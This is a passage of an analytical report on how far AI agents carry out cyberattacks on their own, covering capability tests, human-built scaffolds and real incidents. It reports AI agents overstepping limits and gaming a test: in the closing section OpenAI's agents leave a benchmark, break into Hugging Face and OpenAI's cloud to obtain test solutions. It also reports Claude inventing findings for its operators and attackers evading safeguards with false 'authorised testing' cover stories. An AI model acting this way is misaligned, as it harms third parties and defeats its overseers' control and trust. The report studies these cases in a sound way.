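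Rohlf wrote in April 2024 that there was little evidence that language models could discover or exploit complex or novel flaws. That was a fair judgement of GPT-4, but the results from 2026 show that it no longer holds. Finding an unknown flaw is still much harder for an agent than solving a prepared challenge. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7 per cent on OpenAI's capture-the-flag challenges but solved fewer than one in ten of Irregular's. Astra failed most of Irregular's medium and hard challenges and all of those in the highest category.

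## What people prepare before a run

The agents that found unreported flaws in 2026 still ran on programs that people had written. An unattended attack may be partly the work of those people, depending on what they prepared.

### General and target-specific preparation

General preparation is anything an operator could reuse unchanged on another target. It includes the connecting program, a browser, a standard collection of hacking software, and advice such as to drop an approach that isn't working. Target-specific preparation fits one target or one flaw. Examples are a CVE description, a login for the victim's site, and an exploit written for the product the victim uses.

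A part of the preparation is target-specific if people would have to redo it for a different target.

Preparation can do part of the agent's task only if it is specific to the target. Breaking into a system means finding its weaknesses and working out how to use them. People who know nothing about the target can't do this in advance, however good their tools are. But if they supply an exploit for it, they have already done some of the work, and the agent's score would include it. Similarly, teaching a student algebra and telling her the answer to an exam question both raise her mark, but only telling her the answer makes the mark misleading.

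General preparation can still have a very large effect, as it did in the website test. Exploit libraries can be an intermediate case. A library of thousands of exploits is general, even if it happens to contain the right one, but a library that covers only the flaws in the test is closer to supplying the answers.

### Plain agents on InterCode's challenges

*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, by Palisade Research, shows how well an agent can perform with general preparation. In December 2024, Palisade's best agent solved 81 of 85 InterCode challenges (95 per cent). Previously, GPT-4 had solved 40 of 100 in the original study, Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of 81, and EnIGMA, an agent with specially designed interactive tools, had solved 72 of 100.

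The lead over EnIGMA is smaller than it looks because Palisade left out fifteen challenges, most of which needed web pages that were no longer available. If EnIGMA failed all fifteen, it solved 85 per cent of the rest.

These comparisons also mix different models, so it is fairer to compare set-ups using the same model. In a simple set-up close to InterCode's original, GPT-4o solved 43 of the 85 challenges with ten attempts at each. In Palisade's improved set-up, it solved 79 with five attempts at each. The improved agent could see everything it had done, had more software and more turns, made a plan, and reasoned in writing before each action. In the best version, OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the plan, which added two more solved challenges.

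The researchers then changed one thing at a time:

| Change to the best agent | Challenges solved, of 85 |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| GPT-4o writes the plan instead of o1-preview | 79 |
| No plan | 78 |
| No extra software | 78 |
| Ten turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| No fixed format for the model's output | 73 |
| The smaller GPT-4o mini replaces GPT-4o | 71 |

Removing the output format lowered performance more than any other change except switching to a weaker model, even though the format has nothing to do with hacking. GPT-4o seems to have already known how to solve many of the challenges but had trouble operating the tools.

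None of these changes supplied the solution to a challenge. But the researchers worked out what to change by reading the agent's logs on the same challenges they used for scoring, and they installed software it had tried to use. Repeated adjustments like these can fit an agent to a test without anyone intending it. Testing the agent on new challenges would show how much of the improvement carries over. Memorisation may have helped too, since in one challenge the agent used a web address that belonged to a different challenge.

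### A helper layer for attacks on networks

Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) found an even larger effect of a scaffold in *Incalmo*. They built 40 simulated company networks, each with 22 to 50 computers. An attacker had to get through several computers to reach important data or take control of a key machine. One network imitated the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, in which intruders got in through web servers and copied data from 48 databases.

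Claude Sonnet 4 attacked all 40 networks with two scaffolds. The first gave it a command line and instructions written with an expert's help. The second was Incalmo, a helper layer with about 8,000 lines of code, whereas the website agent had as few as 85. With Incalmo, the model chose among five broad tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another computer, and ordinary programs carried them out. Incalmo also kept a record of the network and could suggest routes through it.

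The model had five attempts of up to 75 minutes on each network with each scaffold. It succeeded on a network if it reached at least one important machine or set of data in any attempt. It succeeded on 3 of the 40 networks with the command line and on 37 with Incalmo. With Incalmo, it succeeded in all five attempts on 28 networks, although it obtained everything of value on only nine.

On ten of the networks, Singer and colleagues tested which parts of the layer mattered. When they replaced the five broad tasks with 19 smaller predefined actions, none of ten models succeeded on any network. Removing access to the record and the suggested routes had a smaller effect, with each model succeeding on one to five fewer networks. Small models with the full layer succeeded on nine networks, while large models without it succeeded on two.

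In a further test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet took over work from the ordinary programs that people had written. The attack failed on all three networks tried when the model replaced every program, but it could still succeed when the model replaced only one, depending on which one. So the programs did things that the model could not yet do reliably by itself.

This help was partly specific to the test networks. The layer did not include their layouts, so the model had to find its own way through them. In the Equifax imitation, it took over a web server that gave it no further access, then tried another and found login details there that opened the databases. But the layer also matched known flaws to ready-made exploits. Anthropic, where one of the researchers works, acknowledges that some of the tools were built with the test scenarios in mind and that an attacker would need new ones for real networks.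 The score of 37 is therefore mainly evidence that Sonnet 4 could plan a route with tools that suited the networks, and much weaker evidence that it could have broken into them on its own.

The model still contributed something that tools alone do not. Caldera, a conventional attack program with more than 1,000 actions, made little progress on the ten networks in its test. But its actions differed from Incalmo's, so the comparison is rough. A better test would replace the model with a fixed rule for choosing among Incalmo's tools.

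### Newer models with less help

Anthropic later compared three agents on one of these networks. Claude Sonnet 3.5 with a command line and standard hacking tools stopped before finding any targets. With Incalmo, the same model got in, but the toolkit identified the flaw and handled the exploit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only the standard tools and recognised the vulnerable software itself. The flaw was already well known, so the model didn't have to discover it, but people no longer had to build knowledge of it into a toolkit.

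A model can also go beyond what people have prepared. In a 2025 simulation with the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), one of the researchers' tools for getting past a Windows security feature sometimes failed. Anthropic reports that in one run Claude Sonnet 4 noticed the failure and used a different known technique. This is a single anecdote, but it is a clear case of an agent adapting when people had prepared a lot of help for it.

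### Britain's network exercises

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tested how far models get in longer attacks. Its exercise The Last Ones simulates a company network with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. People have planted a chain of flaws for the agent to follow. The agent starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in first. No defenders respond, and setting off alarms carries no penalty.

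Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the exercise, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed a second exercise, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer network rather than on the industrial equipment. A newer version completed both exercises, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

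AISI then built Zero Energy, a better-protected network with no planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took control without human help in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the run counts, and TechInformed reports the result for Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

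| Exercise | Model | Runs that reached the end |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished |
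| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

In Zero Energy, people supplied very little that was specific to the target. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the agents began on a computer with access to the network but no login for its Windows systems, and received an objective "and nothing else". They devised and tested techniques and built or repaired their own tools, so they did some of the preparation that people had done for Incalmo. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

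The network was still easier to attack than a well-run company's. It had automatic protection on its computers, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and one Windows security feature was off for technical reasons. A mistake in the router's settings also let the agents reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, although they had to discover this route.

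Active defenders might change the results considerably. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that attacking agents succeeded between 0 and 55 per cent of the time when AI defenders changed the network during the attack. The company sells AI security tools, so it has an interest in this finding. It also used different networks from AISI's.

OpenAI's definition of dangerous ability also depends on how much help people give the model. A model can reach the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety framework by devising and carrying out new attack strategies against hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal". Under this definition, people can do any amount of general preparation but can't give the model help specific to the target. According to Constantin, AISI considers the Zero Energy results consistent with OpenAI's view that both Astra models have reached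 that level.

### Time horizons for security tasks

Completed exercises are too few to show a trend, so researchers also measure time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes human experts, that the model can complete with a given probability. Researchers record or estimate how long experts need for each of many tasks, run the model on all of them, and fit a curve to its success rate as the tasks get longer. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

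In June 2025, Peters (2025) measured a 50 per cent horizon of six minutes for the best models, doubling about every five months. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, later estimated the horizon at roughly three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus estimated that the horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024.

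These two measurements don't form a single trend. Going from six minutes to three hours takes almost five doublings, or about two years at either study's rate, but Opus 4.6 came out only eight months after Peters's measurement. Much of the difference probably comes from the testing methods. Peters gave each model one attempt and relied heavily on estimated human times, while Lyptus tested ten professionals and gave the models two million tokens per task.

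AISI uses a stricter threshold of 80 per cent, with a simple scaffold and 2.5 million tokens per task. It estimated a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, which implies growth of about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which implies about 5.9-fold a year.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test could no longer measure its limit. AISI says its results understate what the models can do because it capped tokens and used a simple scaffold. If the scaffold stayed simple throughout, better scaffolding can't explain the growth, so these figures are better evidence about the models themselves than scores from agents with increasingly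 elaborate scaffolds.

### "People built it, so it is not autonomous"

The argument from human preparation can be laid out like this:

1. An agent could not carry out an attack without a scaffold that people built.
2. If an attack could not have happened without certain people's work, those people carried out part of it.
3. An attack that people partly carried out is not autonomous.
4. Therefore, no attack by such an agent is autonomous.

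The first premise is broadly true, although the agents in Zero Energy made some of their own tools. The third premise is too strict if autonomy is a matter of degree, but it is adequate for the claim that an attack was *fully* autonomous.

The flaw is in the second premise, which equates making something possible with doing it. A locksmith could not open a safe without the person who trained her or the factory that made her tools, but neither opened it. The premise becomes much more plausible if the factory studied that particular safe and cut a key for it.

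When people prepare for a specific target, the agent has less to work out for itself, as it does when an exploit is looked up, but the run can still be unattended. For example, Sonnet 4 with Incalmo ran unattended and adapted its route, although people had already prepared many of the exploits.

General preparation can involve problem-solving too. Incalmo's five tasks reflect how human experts organise an intrusion, so people had solved a part of the problem that recurs in almost every attack. The language model therefore did less planning than it would have done alone. This matters less when judging the agent, because the scaffold is part of it. The consultancy Booz Allen's report *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that the risk comes from the whole system of model, scaffold and tools. Judging the threat to a victim requires looking at that whole system, but a researcher who wants to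 know what a model has learned should test it with as little help as possible.

### A scaffold that anyone can download

Suppose somebody builds a general scaffold once and publishes it. A stranger who doesn't know how to hack, and couldn't have written the scaffold, downloads it, enters a goal and a company's network address, and leaves it to run. The builder has never heard of the company. If the agent finds a weakness, works out how to use it and gets in, neither person solved that problem. Under the second premise, the builder would still have a part in every attack anyone makes with the scaffold, including attacks on networks that didn't exist when the builder finished it.

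If the scaffold contains a ready-made exploit for the company's flaw, the builder solved part of the problem, even without knowing who the victim would be. The stranger's lack of skill doesn't show whether the attack was autonomous, because people have long used conventional exploit kits that they couldn't have written, and those are only automation.

Much of this example already exists. Singer and colleagues published Incalmo's code so that defenders could use it, and people who run Incalmo supply little more than a goal and some details of the network. Criminals have also used open-source frameworks. Capable models are available to download, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best of them trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months. Users can often remove these models' safeguards, and developers can't withdraw the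 models. A full run of The Last Ones with one of them, GLM-5.2, cost about $46, although the model stalled well before the end.

There is less evidence about what a novice could do with all this. Anthropic banned a user with limited coding ability who was developing malware with Claude, but writing malware with a chatbot's help differs from starting an unattended attack. AISI's Zero Energy test did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. To find out, researchers could give the same published scaffold to novices and experts and compare their results on networks that neither group had seen. If the experts did no better, their skill would have added little once the scaffold existed.

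## Who chose the targets in real attacks

Where accounts of real attacks explain how the targets were chosen, a person picked them or set the aim or rules that led to them. Many accounts leave this out. Researchers know exactly what they gave the agent in an experiment, but attackers don't disclose this. Outsiders therefore depend on the company behind the model, the victim, or an investigator who found the attacker's files, each of whom saw only part of the attack. The best-known claims of attacks carried out without people are about what happened after someone had decided to attack.

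All the cases below began with such a decision, unlike the 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent broke into the developer platform Hugging Face.

### Chatbot users in February 2024

On 14 February 2024, about a week after Fang and colleagues published the website experiment, OpenAI and Microsoft reported that five government-linked hacking groups had used OpenAI's models. Two were Chinese, and the others were Iranian, North Korean and Russian. They had asked for help with background research, translation, debugging and phishing messages. OpenAI closed their accounts.

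Neither company described an agent. People carried out whatever the groups did with the answers, and they used the model more like a reference book. The North Korean group asked it to identify experts and organisations working on defence in the Asia-Pacific region, presumably to approach them. The group still had to decide whom to contact, so a model can help find targets without any autonomy.

OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 added little to what attackers could already do with ordinary tools, and Microsoft had found no significant attacks using the models it monitored. Both companies had a commercial interest in these findings, and neither could see what attackers did with models they ran on their own computers. But the findings fit the experiments of the time, in which GPT-4 needed documents and detailed instructions to get into most of the practice websites.

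### The extortion campaign of 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money to keep it private. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Some demands exceeded $500,000.

The operator had written a file of standing instructions for Claude Code, with a cover story about authorised security testing, preferred attack methods, and criteria for ranking targets. Claude Code then scanned thousands of internet-facing systems to find vulnerable ones.

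It is therefore hard to say that any one party chose the targets. The operator decided to extort organisations and wrote down what made a good victim, while the scan determined which organisations were on the list. XBOW's staff had done something similar when they built a scoring system for their bug bounty targets. Setting criteria in this way delegates more than naming a victim does, but much less than letting the agent decide whether to attack anyone.

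According to Anthropic, Claude also decided which data to copy after a break-in, studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes.

Anthropic didn't publish a count of how often the human operator approved or corrected Claude. It described Claude as both a technical consultant and an active operator, which suggests that the person sometimes asked for advice and sometimes let Claude act on its own. It is unknown whether any of the 17 intrusions ran unattended.

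### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic gave a much clearer account of the human role. In mid-September it had detected a campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them.

People chose the target organisations. They also built a framework around Claude Code to split the attack into small tasks, and they misled Claude about the purpose of the work.

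Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign. They decided:

- whether to go from exploring a network to exploiting it;
- whether to use stolen logins to get further in;
- which data to take at the end.

In Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for between one and six hours before a person spent two to twenty minutes reviewing the results.

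These reviews were useful because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported logins that didn't work and presented public information as secrets it had discovered. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The agents that Kinniment and colleagues tested in 2023 had the same weakness, although they were far less capable.

Anthropic called this the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention. The qualifier "substantial" matters because, although the agent clearly adapted to what it found, it did not run unattended or choose which organisations to attack.

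### Doubts about the 80 to 90 per cent

Several security researchers doubted the account within days. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other organisations could look for in their own systems. Dan Tentler, who runs the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else.

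Anthropic said in its report that it notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. That may have helped the victims, but it doesn't let outsiders check the figures. The company also corrected its announcement a day after publishing it. It had first written that the attack made thousands of requests per second, and changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

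Tentler's doubt is less convincing now that models have taken over entire test networks without help, though this doesn't prove that Claude did most of the work in September 2025. Anthropic was in an unusually good position to judge, because it could read the instructions people gave Claude and see when they gave them. Its description of the decision points is probably more reliable than its estimate of the percentage of the work Claude did.

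The percentage depends on what one counts. If an agent sends 5,000 requests in a campaign and people make six decisions, and each counts as one action, the agent did 99.9 per cent of the work. Anthropic gave a lower figure, so it was presumably estimating effort or tasks, but it didn't explain how. Such figures also don't measure how important a decision is. Choosing a government agency as the target takes only a moment, but the rest of the attack depends on it.

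The estimate also covers only the tactical work. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told CyberScoop that the labour-intensive part for people was building the framework. Including that preparation would have made the human share larger.

### Frameworks that other people wrote

In 2026, attackers could skip much of that work by using open-source agent frameworks, which developers had mostly published for legitimate penetration testing. The Google Threat Intelligence Group tracked this in a series of reports.

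In April, the group's head, Sandra Joyce, still said that fully agentic attacks on a mass scale had not been widely observed (Mitchell, 2026, *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*). Two weeks later, the May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a suspected Chinese group that had used two frameworks, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Hexstrike explored what the targets had exposed to the internet and switched tools based on what it found. Strix looked for flaws and checked whether they were real.

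Google wrote that this pointed towards frameworks that could search for weaknesses "with minimal human oversight". The claim is about where the technology was heading, and it covers searching for weaknesses rather than breaking in.

Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published on 30 October, advised defenders on fast intrusions using ARTEX and similar frameworks. Riley's *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (2026) reports two more cases from Google's analysts. One attacker used the framework Cairn during an intrusion in the American aerospace sector. Another used a customised version of PentAGI from late August to early October to scan a wide range of organisations in Asia.

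In both examples, the frameworks automated what Google called "discrete steps" of an intrusion. The attackers presumably did the rest themselves or with other tools. A framework built by someone else provides the general preparation. Someone still has to choose the targets, though an attacker who scans half a continent chooses them only loosely.

### Google's September statement

On 8 September 2026, Google published an edition of its tracker subtitled "From Prompting to Autonomy". According to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*, Google's analysts had seen agents coordinate parts of an attack "under human direction", but had not yet observed a fully autonomous, end-to-end attack on a real target.

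In their main example, an attacker who was probably after money stole login credentials. According to SiliconANGLE, the attacker first broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then built a framework from a coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions. The framework followed prepared playbooks to scan and to collect credentials. It dealt with technical faults and changed its network addresses without an operator.

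ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* differs on how the attack began, reporting that the attackers also used AI agents for the initial break-in. It says the attack went from break-in to mass collection of credentials in less than six hours.

The two accounts imply different degrees of autonomy. In SiliconANGLE's, a person broke in, which is the step the website experiment tested, and the agent took over afterwards, while in ITPro's, agents took part throughout. Google's statement that it had seen no end-to-end autonomous attack is compatible with both, because even in ITPro's account a person could have directed the agents during the break-in.

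### What Google found in November

Ten weeks later, on 16 November, Google announced that this had changed. Its analysts had found a framework called exploit_agent on a server that its owner had left exposed to the internet. According to Riley, the framework continuously compares the code of popular web applications before and after each security patch, identifies the flaw the patch fixed, drafts an exploit and runs it automatically. Anthropic had tested in a laboratory whether models could turn patches into exploits, but someone had now built a tool that also used the exploits.

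The headlines went beyond the finding. Google titled one announcement *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) and used it to promote its AI defence product. In *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, Otto (2026) writes that AI ran the whole attack, with no human in the loop at any stage of the intrusion.

But in the sentence Otto quotes from its November report, Google claims only that attackers had fully automated "vulnerability discovery and exploitation without a human in the loop". These steps get an attacker into a system. The attacker then usually explores the network, keeps access and takes data.

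Google's analysts did find signs of these later stages on the server. It held data from victims, along with scripts for exploring networks, guessing passwords and keeping access to hacked websites. One script removed tools that rival attackers had left behind. This doesn't establish that the agents ran the scripts by themselves. A person could have run them after exploit_agent had broken in, since attackers used similar scripts long before language models existed.

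The evidence published so far therefore suggests that AI has exploited real systems unattended, which is a considerable step, but not that it has carried out an entire intrusion unattended. In the September case, by contrast, a person gained access and parts of what followed ran unattended, at least according to SiliconANGLE.

Google didn't identify who had built the framework. The configuration file contained a comment in Russian with instructions to enter the access keys for the language models "right here, not in the chat", so the operator, or somebody working with them, had to supply access to the models. The comment also reads like a note that a coding chatbot leaves for the person it is helping. If a chatbot wrote it, that person used Russian with the chatbot, which is still a clue to who they were. It would also mean that nobody had to write the whole framework by hand.

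The choice of targets is less clear. The framework picked flaws according to which patches came out, so the vendors' release schedules partly determined which websites it could attack. But a flaw in a popular application exists on websites worldwide, and the victim data pointed mainly to French sites in media, entertainment and education. Google's analysts inferred that the operator was most interested in these. That is plausible, because comparing patches gives no reason to prefer French sites. But the operator may just have happened to have a list of French addresses, or the flawed product may be especially common in France.

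On the three properties of autonomy, exploit_agent appears to run unattended as far as exploitation. It adapts by writing a new exploit for each patch, though always within the same fixed cycle. There is no sign that it chooses targets for reasons of its own.

### Two weeks of attacks on Perplexity

A case that the AI company Perplexity published in December 2026 shows more of an agent's work. An attacker using an AI agent spent about two weeks in late October and early November trying to get into Perplexity's systems and failed. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) says the attacker wanted credentials for Amazon's cloud service that would give access to two of the newest AI models.

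While the attack was still under way, Perplexity's investigators traced it to a server whose owner had left more than 10,000 files open to anyone. The files showed that the attacker used Cairn, the same framework as in the aerospace case. In *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies*, Markovic (2026) explains that the operator sets a goal, and Cairn then records what it learns as facts and assigns tasks to worker agents, which can create further tasks.

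In one campaign, a single worker created 276 follow-up tasks over 19.5 hours and ran up to 14 at once. The agents declared 37 lines of attack dead ends but later used 19 of them as starting points for something new. This is good evidence that the agents adapted, whereas the single GPT-4 agent of 2024 had tended to stick to one type of attack.

The server also held files on attacks against two other companies, and those attacks got much further. Markovic reports that at one company, the agent found a customer's access token in old versions of some code. The company had deleted the token from the code without disabling it. The agent used it to take administrator control of that customer's workspace.

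This is closer to a whole intrusion than what Google described in November, because the agent found a way in, used it and took secrets. It didn't need to write an exploit, since the exposed token gave it access. An agent with a broad goal can also reach victims that nobody picked. Here, the operator may have named the company, but probably had never heard of the customer until the agent found the token.

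According to The Hacker News, the agent ran "almost entirely on its own". Neither account explains what the exceptions were, how the attacker chose Perplexity and the two other companies, or why the probing stopped within a week of the first large sweep. The operator may have given up, moved on to a better target, or run out of money for the models.

Perplexity also has an interest in the story, because its own agent product flagged the attack and repelling an autonomous attacker makes a company look better than repelling a script. But Perplexity had both its own logs and the attacker's files, which is more evidence than most victims have.

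### Five attacks in Switzerland

On 24 November 2026, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the country's first cyberattacks carried out "with the assistance of an AI agent". According to the agency's *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, every such case it knew of by then had succeeded.

Two days later the agency's director, Florian Schütz, told the broadcaster SRF that four of five attacks had succeeded. Three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and two of these succeeded without causing major disruption. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) points out that nobody has explained why the count changed, and that the attackers are unknown.

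The NCSC does not state who chose the targets in the five attacks, whether anyone approved steps, or which framework the attackers used. It says that agents of this type generally search for vulnerabilities, select tools and plan the next steps independently, but it does not say whether the agents in these attacks did so. "Assistance" could mean anything from running a whole intrusion to scanning for old flaws.

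Italy's national incident response team made a stronger claim the same week. It wrote that, in cases it had observed itself, agents running in parallel without human input broke into a large number of systems within a few hours. The Hacker News reports this alongside a statement by Britain's cybersecurity agency, which has seen a marked rise in "AI-assisted" attacks since September. The Italian claim covers only the period when the agents were running, so someone may still have given them a list of addresses beforehand.

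### How investigators infer that nobody was there

Proving that a person took part in an attack is much easier than proving that nobody did. One message from the operator partway through a run is enough to show that a person was involved, but ruling that out requires a complete record, which investigators almost never have. They rely on three kinds of evidence instead.

At the attack's peak, the attacker sent Perplexity more than 200 requests a second, which is too fast for a person to type, so a program must have sent them. The speed doesn't show that a language model chose the requests, because an ordinary scanner can be just as fast. It is also weak evidence about the rest of the attack, because the three bursts that Perplexity described lasted about 43 minutes in total, out of two weeks. A person could have read the results after each burst and decided what to try next without slowing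 any of them down.

Investigators also use speed to infer that AI wrote an exploit. In late August 2026, attackers exploited two flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers, before the public knew about them. Researchers using language models produced working exploits within a day of disclosure. Three days later, a campaign began that hit hundreds of organisations, and Riley writes that its operators are also believed to have used language models. The timing fits, but working exploits already existed by then, so the operators could have copied one instead.

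Each party sees a different part of an attack. The model's developer can read what the operator told the model, as Anthropic could in 2025, but not what the operator did elsewhere or after switching to another model. The exploit_agent framework used several models, some of them on the attacker's own machines, so no single developer could have seen all of its activity.

A victim sees only the requests that arrive, and so can't tell whether a ten-minute pause means that a person was reading a report, that the model was working through a long problem, or that the program was waiting to avoid attention.

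**Seized files** can include the agent's own records, which makes them the best source on how it worked. Perplexity could count dead ends because Cairn had recorded them. But files also show what someone intended, which is not always what happened. A setting for automatic exploitation proves that the tool had such a mode, but not that anyone used it. Stolen data on the same server proves that the attacker had victims, but the attacker may have stolen it without this tool.

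The style of seized code can show that AI wrote it. In May, Google's analysts concluded with high confidence that criminals had used a model to find and exploit an unknown flaw, partly because the code contained textbook-like explanations and an invented severity score. They may well be right, but this evidence concerns who prepared the exploit, and people were planning to carry out the attack.

Writers can also credit the wrong party when the evidence is ambiguous. The attacker on Perplexity used more than 40 disposable accounts. Perplexity wrote that the agent had rotated through them, but one sentence in The Hacker News attributes this to the operator. Setting up accounts is a small task, but the same confusion over who approved a step or picked a company would make the attack seem more or less autonomous than it was.

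The attacks that investigators find are probably not typical either. According to Riley, unrestricted agents leave a noisy trail, which for now makes the frameworks easier to detect. Google found exploit_agent on a server that its owner had left open, and much of the detail about the attack on Perplexity comes from the same kind of mistake. A careful operator who checks each step and secures the server is less likely to appear in a report, so published cases may exaggerate how often attackers let agents run alone.

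An investigator could get better evidence by comparing the framework's full record with the model developer's logs and the victim's. If all three matched and contained no human message between the goal and the theft, it would be reasonable to call the run unattended, even if someone had been watching and ready to stop it.

### The cases at the six points

The table shows what the published accounts support. "Unknown" means the accounts don't establish who chose the targets; a person may still have chosen them.

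| Case | Preparing the scaffold | Describing the flaw | Carrying out commands | Choosing the goal and target | Approving or correcting | Ending the run or using its result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-linked users, reported February 2024 | No scaffold described | No agent to describe it to | People | People, in one case with research by the model | People | People |
| Extortion, reported August 2025 | Operator's instructions, added to Anthropic's coding agent | Unknown | Largely the agent | Operator set the aim and ranking criteria; a scan found candidates | Unknown how often | Agent set and wrote demands; the rest unknown |
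| Espionage, reported November 2025 | People | Unknown; the agent searched for flaws | Largely the agent | People | People, at perhaps four to six points | People decided which data to take |
| Credential theft, reported September 2026 | Attacker, with a chatbot and playbooks | Unknown | Agent after the break-in; accounts differ on the break-in itself | Unknown | Nobody for technical faults; otherwise unknown | Unknown |
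| exploit_agent, reported November 2026 | Unidentified people, perhaps with a chatbot | Nobody; the framework worked from vendors' patches | Framework, up to exploitation; then unknown | Unknown; victims mainly French | Nobody up to exploitation, according to Google; then unknown | Unknown |
| Perplexity and two other companies, reported December 2026 | Cairn's developers; operator's additions unknown | Unknown | Largely the agent | Operator set the goal; choice of companies unknown | Unknown, but apparently little | Unknown |
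| Five Swiss attacks, reported November 2026 | Developers of unnamed frameworks; the rest unknown | Unknown | Agent, to an unknown extent | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

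## When agents attacked systems outside their assignment

The attacks by criminals and states all began with a person who wanted to attack someone. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its AI agents on a security benchmark when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, although nobody had asked them to. This is the clearest real case so far of agents choosing their own target, the third sense of autonomy, though the goal they were pursuing came from people.

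### What OpenAI had assigned

The ExploitGym benchmark tests whether a model can find and exploit vulnerabilities by itself. OpenAI (2026) says it tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never intended to release. To measure the most they could do, it reduced their refusals of hacking tasks and left off the filters that normally block dangerous activity. The models were supposed to hack, but only within the test.

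The agents left the test environment and took test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. OpenAI writes that the agents had inferred on their own that Hugging Face might host ExploitGym's solutions. They ran their own code on 41 of the platform's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which describes OpenAI's later technical report.

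*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 700 agents joined the attack. They most often did so to learn how the benchmark scored them, and in other cases to get solutions, credentials or shared infrastructure.

### From break-in to acknowledgement

The main dates in 2026 are these:

- 27 June: a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents. The staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue.
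- About 11–12 July: the agents spread through several of Hugging Face's internal systems over a weekend.
- The following week: Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut the agents out.
- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed it, without knowing whose agents they were.
- 19 July: OpenAI's agents began an attack that gave them administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems.
- 21 July: OpenAI acknowledged that its models had carried out the intrusion at Hugging Face.

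OpenAI says that its security team discovered the activity internally, but Hugging Face had begun to contain it by the time the two companies were in contact. The Decoder says that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

### What Hugging Face could tell from its logs

Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent system had driven the intrusion "end to end". The company used its own AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It also thought the attacker's scaffold looked like one built for security research, which was a good guess.

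Hugging Face could not tell which model the agents used. It suggested that they used either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open model without restrictions. It did not consider that a developer might be running its own models with their refusals deliberately reduced.

Like other victims, Hugging Face couldn't see the agents' instructions, so it couldn't rule out from its own evidence that a person had chosen the target. The evidence that nobody did comes from OpenAI, which had the instructions and the agents' written reasoning.

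### Goal, aim and target

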